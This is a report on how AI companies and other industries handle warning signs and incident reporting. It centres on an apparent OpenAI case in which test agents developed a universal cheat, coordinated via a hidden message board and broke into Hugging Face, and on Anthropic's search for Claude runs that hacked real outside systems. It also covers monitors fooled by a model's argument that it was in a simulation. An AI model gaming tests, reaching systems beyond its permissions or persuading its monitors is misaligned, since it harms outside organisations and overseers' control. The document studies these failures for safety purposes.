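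The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test with a severe alert stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false. The short deadline makes sense because agents work quickly. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

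However, a deadline alone might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders had already worked out that the activity was real, but they had no shared view of how serious it was. The new rule would have made them pause only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe, so its effect depends largely on which alerts OpenAI puts in that category.

The rule about restarts may be more valuable. Before 7 July, someone responsible for approving the restart could have asked every team that worked with these agents what it had seen. The late-May observations might then have reached the leaders in time. The rule will work only if it requires the approver to ask, because an approver who reads only the incident file will learn just what the responders already knew.

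### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's case is especially useful because the company found its incidents by reviewing old records, without an alert or complaint to prompt it.

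Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, Anthropic began on 23 July to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had known. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

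The search was quick but incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

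Anthropic knew of no such incidents until late July, although its files had contained evidence of one since January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents in the first search involved six of the 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 per cent of the total, and they would also have had to recognise an incident when they read it.

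A company that has announced no incidents of this kind may have safer agents, or it may never have searched its records. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company says what it searched and how. Regulators and customers should treat "we have found nothing" as informative only when the company includes those details.

The first scan in Anthropic's larger search would probably have missed a model that did something dangerous without leaving any sign of internet access. Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the models they watch. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the first three incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the worst case because they accepted the model's long argument that it was in a simulation.

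### People, monitors and false alarms

Monitors also miss many ordinary faults in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, and monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent.

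The difference seems to come largely from immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. A standard monitor can detect that a service is slow or has stopped responding. It is less likely to detect that a chatbot is giving fluent but useless answers, so users often report that kind of fault.

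These were mostly faults such as slow responses and failed deployments, and they all came from one company, so we can't use the 38.3 per cent to estimate what share of misbehaving agents people would catch. The figure also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Still, Sidhu and colleagues reasonably take it as a sign of gaps in automated coverage. They add that signs of trouble are often spread across the developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build on its models, and that some harms are visible only to the people who suffer them. A developer that relies on monitors alone will miss those harms.

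The OpenAI case suggests the opposite. A team noticed the first signs in May, but monitors raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The company had two chances to act on the monitors' alerts before the break-in at Hugging Face, but people missed both, a problem that better monitors would not have solved.

More sensitive monitors also produce more false alarms. In the Microsoft data, 11.0 per cent of monitor alerts in AI services were false, compared with 3.8 per cent in other services. Chen and colleagues point out that false alarms take engineers away from real incidents and delay repairs. One monitor in their study raises an alert when more than 4 per cent of requests fail within an hour. If engineers lower that threshold, they will learn of some problems sooner but also investigate more false alarms.

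About nine in ten alerts were real, however, so an 11 per cent false alarm rate is not a reason to ignore them. The rate is likely to be far higher when monitors look for something very rare. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and reviewing them turned up only four serious incidents. At one minute per flag and 2,000 hours a year, one person would have needed about 77 years to check them all. Companies therefore let one AI system check the alarms that another raises, despite the risk that an agent's reasoning will persuade the checker.

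Whether a company should pause a run depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If, for example, a break-out would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, the company should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real is above about 1 in 1,000. So OpenAI's 30-minute rule could be sensible even if nearly all the pauses proved unnecessary.

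That calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who answer them. Someone who has cleared 50 false alerts in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Problems had been arriving that spring faster than the company could filter or fix them, which may have contributed. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

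A company can limit the damage by reserving its loudest alarms for agents that could reach something important, and by having a second person check a sample of the alerts that the first reviewer dismissed. The second check takes little work and shows whether reviewers have stopped paying attention.

### Judging missed signals fairly

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was predictable all along. It makes stories about missed signals more convincing than they should be. Even Turner, who spent years tracing the warnings before disasters, cautioned against judging decision-makers "too harshly" using knowledge they did not have.

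*Barry Turner* also quotes Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who argued that some accidents in complex systems are inevitable, on a related problem. Accident investigators examine systems that failed, but not systems with the same characteristics that didn't. Dismissing an alert shortly before an accident looks less damning if staff had correctly dismissed 200 similar alerts that year. To judge the decision of 27 June, we would need to know how many such alerts OpenAI's on-call staff had handled, and how many had turned out to be harmless.

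*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the 1988 failure of an Aloha Airlines fuselage to challenge the belief that every failure involves an error and that somebody could in principle have foreseen it. Downer calls the exceptions "epistemic accidents", which happen because experts' knowledge is incomplete, even when nobody has been careless.

The OpenAI incident was partly like this, since the agents exploited software flaws nobody had known about. But OpenAI did not have to predict those flaws. Its staff had seen agents on the internet in May and could have asked how they got there without permission.

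It is fairer to judge these decisions by what people knew at the time, or could have learned by asking a colleague. By that standard, the decision of 27 June was an understandable mistake. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then the responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, and people elsewhere in the company had known about the message board since May. Delaying the restart by a few days to ask around would have done little harm compared with what followed.

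Hindsight also makes remedies look better than they are. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but the company had used lessons from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A monitor that catches the incident its designers studied may still miss the next one, which could look quite different.

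Unannounced drills give better evidence. A company can stage a harmless breach without telling the staff on call, then see whether anyone notices and how far up the company they report it. OpenAI plans a similar check, using automated probes to regularly test whether its controls work. Responders can also write down why they dismissed an alert and what would have changed their minds. If the alert later turns out to have mattered, investigators can judge the decision by what the responders knew at the time.

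## Getting people to speak up

Someone who notices a warning sign has to decide whether to tell anyone, and that decision depends a good deal on what happened to the last person who did. The best-known evidence comes from a 1996 study of hospital drug errors by Amy Edmondson, who researches how organisations learn, and its main result was the opposite of what she expected.

### The wards that recorded more errors

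Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes Edmondson's paper on whether well-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. Of the 289 staff surveyed about their unit's leadership and teamwork, 159 replied. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, spent time in each unit and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

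Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and were higher in units whose staff rated their managers more highly. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal their errors. The investigators could count only the errors they detected, and they relied partly on nurses to tell them about errors. In a hypothetical example, a unit that makes 20 errors and reveals 80 per cent of them would show 16, while a unit that makes 30 and reveals 20 per cent would show 6 and look much safer despite being more dangerous.

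Several other results fit this explanation. Ranking the units by openness gave the same order as ranking them by error rate, except that one unit was out of place. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, but at 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

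Eight units is a small sample, though. A rough calculation suggests that the true correlation behind the 0.74 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate errors made from errors detected, so the study can't show whether open units are safer. Still, it is a good reason for managers not to reward a unit for a low error count without knowing how the unit got it.

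The differences were between units of the same hospital, and Edmondson thought they came from particular doctors and nurse managers. If AI companies are similar, one research team may report everything while a neighboring team reports nothing, and a company-wide average would hide this.

### What later research confirmed and qualified

Edmondson later used the term psychological safety for the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being humiliated or punished. Many studies have asked staff whether they feel this way and whether they think their workplace is safe. Far fewer have compared psychological safety with recorded events. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine such studies in health care. Five showed a significant link, and the reviewers felt unable to draw a clear conclusion.

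Two of the nine studies found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher, the reverse of Edmondson's result. One of these counted only errors that had harmed a patient, which are harder to hide, so its lower numbers may reflect safer care. But a lower count alone can't show whether people made fewer errors or reported fewer of them, an ambiguity Edmondson also ran into.

In a study of 78 staff in a radiation oncology department, psychological safety predicted whether people would report an event, but the effect was weaker the further the event was from causing harm. This is troubling for anyone who hopes to learn from near misses. The doctors felt safest but used the reporting system less than other staff. Perhaps they felt comfortable enough to mention a problem to a colleague and fix it, and saw no need for a form.

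People also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with fear. Edmondson and Anita Tucker observed 26 nurses dealing with everyday problems such as missing supplies. In 93 per cent of cases, the nurses worked around the problem without telling anyone who could have fixed its cause. They were busy, and their profession admired people who coped alone. An engineer who restarts a crashed test without reporting the crash may be doing the same thing.

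Some research suggests that openness works better when people also feel responsible for results. Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson's *Speaking Up and Taking Action* (2024) surveyed 14,943 health workers and found that psychological safety was associated with safety improvement, more strongly where staff treated problems as something to solve together. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations* summarises a study of 545 New York City schools in which psychological safety alone was associated with poorer results, and a sense of accountability with better ones. Even the "low" schools averaged 2.6 out of 4 for psychological safety, so the study is little guide to workplaces where people are frightened. It also measured test results, not safety.

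Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, go further and argue that very high levels of psychological safety can harm routine work, though less so where a team holds itself accountable. Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, a critical summary, objects that the declines in performance were very small and based on sparse data. This evidence suggests that a manager who thanks people for speaking up but does nothing with what they said will get little benefit from it, though it doesn't justify making people afraid.

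### Error, shortcut or recklessness

People will also want to know what could get them punished, and an organisation with a just culture tries to tell them in advance. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose 2001 paper made the idea influential in American health care, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that seems justified to the person taking it, as when a nurse skips a second identity check because she knows the patient. Recklessness is a choice to put others in harm's way, like driving drunk.

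Errors, shortcuts and recklessness call for different responses. A flowchart from UMMS (2020), a hospital system in Maryland, tells managers to console someone who made an error, coach someone who took a shortcut, and consider corrective action against someone who was reckless. In all three cases, it also tells them to look for a failure in the system.

If an engineer at an AI company restarts an evaluation after an unexplained alert, we can't decide how to treat her from the restart alone.

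| | What she did | Response to her | What else to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | She meant to restart a different test and picked the wrong one from a list | Console her | Two tests with nearly identical names |
| At-risk behaviour | She assumed the alert was false, like the last 30, and had results due that morning | Coach her | The false alerts and the deadline |
| Recklessness | She knew the agent had reached a live company system, and switched off the monitor before restarting | Discipline her | A monitor that one person can switch off |

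Marx insists that managers should judge the choice and ignore the outcome. The company should discipline her for the reckless restart even if it does no damage, and coach her for the shortcut even if it ends with an agent breaking into another company. Few organisations do this. Marx describes hospitals where the rule in practice was "no harm, no foul". Staff went unpunished for dangerous habits until a patient was hurt, and then managers went after whoever had touched the patient last. He also worried that a big accident could undo a just culture, because the press and prosecutors would want someone to blame.

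In the substitution test, reviewers consider whether a competent peer would have done the same, which helps them separate a bad choice from a bad situation. NHS England's *Being fair tool* has one of the most careful versions. Managers may use it only after an investigation of the whole system has begun to raise concerns about an individual, and someone from the safety team must work through it with someone from the workforce team.

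They first ask whether peers with comparable experience would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, they go back to investigating the system, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If peers would have acted differently, they ask whether the person had the same training as those peers and proper supervision. They then ask whether an agreed procedure existed and whether it was workable in practice. They consider recklessness, illness and mitigating circumstances only after these questions.

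The company could show the alert the engineer saw to four others on the on-call rota, without telling them the outcome, and ask what they would have done. If three of them would have restarted the test, dismissing her would achieve little, because her replacement would probably do the same.

The test misses bad habits that a whole group shares. Marx estimated that doctors on their rounds followed hand-washing standards only about half the time, so a doctor who didn't wash would pass. That is a reason not to single out the doctor, but the habit is still unsafe. The test is also harder to apply at AI companies, because their engineers have few settled practices to compare anyone with. If a company wants to treat restarting after a severe alert as reckless, it has to write the rule first and then enforce it on everyone, including the people whose results it is waiting for. Marx warned that employees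 "will call their bluff" if managers announce such a rule and then ignore it.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has worked in aviation and health care, thinks that who decides what is blameworthy matters more than finding a clear line. Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that blame is a judgement people make afterwards, not a property of the act. Tests like Marx's depend on whether someone knowingly broke a procedure, but people in complicated jobs adapt procedures all the time to get the work done. Calling this a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong.

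He gives the example of a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. People could have asked how the country checks foreign surgeons' skills, or why this one had medical students assisting him when he needed junior doctors. Each explanation of the deaths leads to a different remedy, and prosecuting the surgeon does nothing about the staffing.

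Who judges an incident also affects how much people report. Dekker cites a 50 per cent drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), he describes research in American hospitals that found doctors typically thought the results of just-culture procedures were fair, while nurses typically thought they were unfair. He recommends panels that include people from different levels of the hierarchy, such as an operating theatre nurse when the case concerns a surgeon.

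Robert Wachter, the physician interviewing Dekker, asked him what to do about staff who don't follow reasonable safety standards. Dekker said he would consider punishing individuals only once he was completely convinced that every reasonable system explanation had been ruled out. Wachter objected that staff could then use the system as an excuse, and refuse to wash their hands because they disliked the colour of the soap. Dekker called that attitude nonsense, but said he would rather ask how medical education allows it to flourish than punish doctors one at a time. His standard for punishment is probably too high, because an investigator can nearly always find one more thing the organisation could have done. Reason's point about habitual rule-breakers also still holds: their colleagues bear the risk while the investigator keeps looking for system explanations.

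But organisations can accept Dekker's objection and still use the tests. He agrees that they are a reasonable start, and a written test at least makes it harder for a powerful manager to invent a standard after the event. NHS England partly meets his concern by requiring two departments to apply the tool together, although it doesn't require a peer of the accused to take part. An AI company could go further by naming a panel before any incident, with an on-call engineer and a safety specialist from outside the accused person's chain of command. The accused engineer's own manager shouldn't decide whether the deadline excuses her, because the manager may have set it.

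### Ways to raise a concern

Dekker describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer where two vials lay side by side, both with yellow labels and caps. One held a drug that paralyses the patient and the other a drug that reverses the paralysis. He gave the wrong one. The patient was not harmed, and when the anaesthetist mentioned the mistake to his colleagues, he learned that they had made it too and that none of them had spoken out about it.

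A blameless post-mortem is meant to bring out what the people involved in an incident know. Each of them writes down what they saw, knew and did, without treating anyone as the culprit. This works well for problems everybody has noticed, but less well for a worry that only one person has, because nobody else knows there is anything to review.

Anonymous reporting can help someone who is afraid of their manager, but it offers little protection in a small team. If only four people saw AI agents using a hidden message board, a report about it must have come from one of them. The company then has to protect the reporter by watching how managers treat all four afterwards.

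Staff who are concerned about an executive decision, such as a launch date, need a way to reach the board without going through the executives who made it, and somebody independent needs to receive their concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Outside auditors could fill some of this gap, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to interview staff.

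Contracts can also silence people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to use such agreements to block criticism over risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

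A company can drop non-disparagement agreements and still protect its secrets, because confidentiality agreements protect those separately. Cases are harder when someone can't explain a safety concern without revealing confidential information.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

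According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three fired researchers published a letter on 8 October denying misconduct. They addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory groups, and wrote that communications about the firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They feared that this was chilling a culture of open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied the next day that it had acted on a "breach of trust" after an investigation, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

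ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

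An outsider can't tell from this who is right. In its October statement, OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled or what harm could have followed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

To apply the tests above, we would need to know whether another researcher assigned to work with METR would have shared the same material, whether colleagues had done so before without trouble, and whether the rule was workable for people whose job was to talk to outsiders. We would also need to know who made the decision. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI was judging how an employee had dealt with the body investigating OpenAI, a situation in which Dekker would want someone other than OpenAI involved in the decision.

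The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who was right. If employees can't tell what the three did wrong, the cautious ones will probably avoid anything similar, including conversations that the company wants them to have. So far, the claim that this has happened comes from the researchers, who are parties to the dispute. Better evidence would be the number of internal concerns staff raised in the months before and after, or a confidential survey run by someone outside the company. An independent reviewer could also publish the rule and say whether OpenAI had applied it evenly, without revealing the information itself.

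### Whistleblower laws

An employee who can't get a concern resolved inside the company may consider reporting it to the authorities. California and the European Union now have laws that protect some AI staff who make such reports, and members of the US Congress have proposed a similar federal law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
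| Status | Took effect on 1 January 2026 | Extended to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Bill, as introduced in May 2025 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed areas of EU law | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses, and serious dangers the company has failed to address |
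| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or the employer |

SB 53 is the most closely tailored to frontier developers, but it is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer on a product team who comes across a hazard may not count as a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. The most useful part of SB 53 may be the ordinary reporting channels it requires. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates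 on how their reports are being handled, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

The EU directive covers more people, but it mainly protects those who report breaches of law, and in a young sector many dangerous things are not yet illegal. The federal bill would protect someone who reports a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no rule forbids it. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights.

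These laws would be an awkward fit for a dispute like the one at OpenAI. METR is a private organisation, so it isn't among the outside recipients named in SB 53, and sharing information with it is not the same as reporting to a public authority. Aviation has a different kind of protection, immunity for reports to an independent safety body, which AI largely lacks.

### Why whistleblowing is a backstop

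Even a generous whistleblower law would cover few of the warnings that matter most for learning. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another notes, which was odd and worth discussing. But it would have been hard to describe this as a specific danger to more than 50 people, and no sensible employee would have taken it to the attorney general. The natural thing was to tell the people running the tests.

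External routes are also slow. The EU directive generally gives an employer up to three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done about a report. By comparison, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems about six weeks after that first sighting. Legal protection mostly helps after the employee has been harmed. She may lose her job and then spend years proving that her report was the reason.

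The laws are still worth having. Some managers will hide a serious hazard if they think nobody else will hear of it, and they are less likely to try if employees can safely report it outside the company. When an employee does, the company should investigate the hazard and find out whether she had tried to report it internally first. If she had, somebody received the warning and did nothing. If she hadn't, the company should ask her colleagues whether they would have reported it internally.

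## Confidential reporting and legal protection

People who report a mistake may be giving evidence to those who could punish them for it. Aviation reduced this problem by letting people report to a body that has no power to punish them, and by restricting what the regulator can do with their reports. A legal promise of this kind is called a safe harbour. The best-known example, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), was created because pilots at one airline never heard about a near miss at another.

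### The near miss before the crash

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

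The FAA, which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. Pilots had good reason to distrust it, since the agency receiving their reports could also suspend their licences. The FAA soon decided that more people would report if somebody else received the reports. That August it signed an agreement with NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for it. Wei and Heim attribute part of the success of ASRS to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

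### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. She fills in a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details and sends it to NASA. An analyst who knows her branch of aviation reads the report and can call her if anything is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy. The analyst also deletes anything else that could identify her or anyone else involved. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, records no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over handling the reports.

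If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing airport procedure, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible but can't order it to act. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database and quotes some in a monthly newsletter.

The returned strip matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, for example from a controller. The FAA can't ask NASA for the report or use it against her, but it can investigate with other evidence and find that she broke a rule. Even then, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

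- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or signs that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in breach of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the breach, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who broke a rule on purpose can't get this waiver, but the FAA still can't use her report against her. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of these to the FAA with the names still on them, and also sends the crime reports to the Justice Department and the accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

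The word "inadvertently" can exclude conduct that was not deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm article, describes a pilot who lost the waiver because the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that his conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Many of the shortcuts that David Marx calls at-risk behaviour could be judged the same way. An AI scheme would need to cover them, because decisions such as letting a test continue after an alert are rarely accidental.

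NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Most reports do not lead to an alert, but analysts can still use them to study wider problems. ASRS contributed a good deal to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

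### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark made reporting compulsory in aviation and gave legal protection to people who report. In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers were afraid to report their mistakes, and parliament changed the law the following year. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, the aviation guidelines that Reason wrote about, Danish pilots, controllers and mechanics must report certain events within 72 hours or risk punishment. In return, the authorities can't use a report to prosecute or discipline the person who made it, unless there was an accident, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Officials who break the promise of confidentiality can also be punished.

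Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Nearly all the increase must have come from events that people would previously have kept to themselves, since the danger of flying had not risen in proportion. However, the law introduced the duty to report and the legal protection for reporters together, so we can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

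In the Netherlands, by contrast, Dekker recounts that incident reports fell by half after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over an incident in which nobody was hurt. In December 1998, an airliner had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Denmark and the Netherlands are only two examples, and neither had a comparison group. Still, the changes were large and in the directions one would expect if fear of punishment had been keeping people quiet.

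### A legal privilege for hospitals

In 2005 the US Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which protects reports by health care organisations as well as by individuals. A hospital can send accounts and analyses of its errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that looks for patterns across many hospitals. Those documents are privileged, so a patient's lawyers generally can't obtain them or use them in federal or state court. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital can't hide the facts of a case by copying them into a report.

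Physicians seemed to want such a law. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were safe from legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit has to hand over documents. But hospitals were slow to use the law. The detailed rules took effect only in 2009, and ten years later the US health department's inspector general found that 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation. Some of the others thought that working with one would duplicate what they already did.

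Courts also made the protection less certain. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to make. Hospitals' lawyers could no longer be sure in advance which documents were protected, and this uncertainty made the privilege less useful.

Even a clear promise only removes a reason to stay silent, and people also need a reason to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a railway version of ASRS, run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

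### Seven choices for an AI scheme

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe reporting systems by seven design choices. The last column of the table applies their framework to one possible AI scheme for learning from events that have not yet done serious harm.

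| Choice | Main options | ASRS | A learning scheme for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Staff, companies, users or victims; a regulator or another body | Anyone, but mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Staff and companies, to a body that can't punish them |
| Type of event | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security, because an agent that escapes a test may break into other systems |
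| How far the danger got | From a hazard to actual harm | Anything short of an accident | Hazards, near misses and control incidents without serious harm |
| Obligation | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary, beside a separate duty to report serious harm |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names removed after review | Confidential, with anonymity for staff who want it |
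| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audits or enforcement | Alerts, research and published reports | Alerts to other developers, with details withheld if attackers could use them |

A reporting system's goal largely determines its other design choices. A body that wants to learn needs people to volunteer information, so it tends to promise confidentiality and avoid penalties. A body that wants to hold firms responsible needs names, compulsory reports and the power to act on them. Wei and Heim found that systems designed to do both are rare. People who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer information, and an inspector who has promised not to use a report can't easily base enforcement on it.

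Many industries run several reporting systems at once. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, as well as compulsory reporting of certain accidents and collisions. By one estimate, makers of medical devices submit about 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. AI probably needs a compulsory system for serious harm and a protected one for everything else, run by separate bodies.

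Another reason to keep the regulator out of the protected system is that, as Wei and Heim point out, it may not want to collect too many reports, since a large number can make it look as if it has failed. A body that does not police the industry has less to fear from bad news.

They doubt, however, that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. General-purpose AI can cause harm in many industries, so no single group of professionals sees most of it. A friendly relationship between a regulator and a few powerful companies could also lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees.

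### Who needs protecting

ASRS mainly protects individuals who hold licences. A pilot fears losing her licence, and because the FAA issues it, a promise from the FAA removes much of the danger. An AI engineer has no such licence and may fear her employer, but outside authorities and plaintiffs are more likely to pursue the company, which could face fines, lawsuits and orders to stop testing. No single agency can promise protection from all of these.

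The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident shows how legally exposed a company can be. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve its internal reviews, records of earlier break-ins by its models, and any concerns or recommendations about safeguards in testing, and warned that a court could penalise it if it didn't. They also told it to stop the kind of test that had led to the incident until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

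Alabama, one of the 15, opened its own investigation. The state said it wanted to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws, and published a subpoena with 16 requests (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, press release, 24 August 2026).

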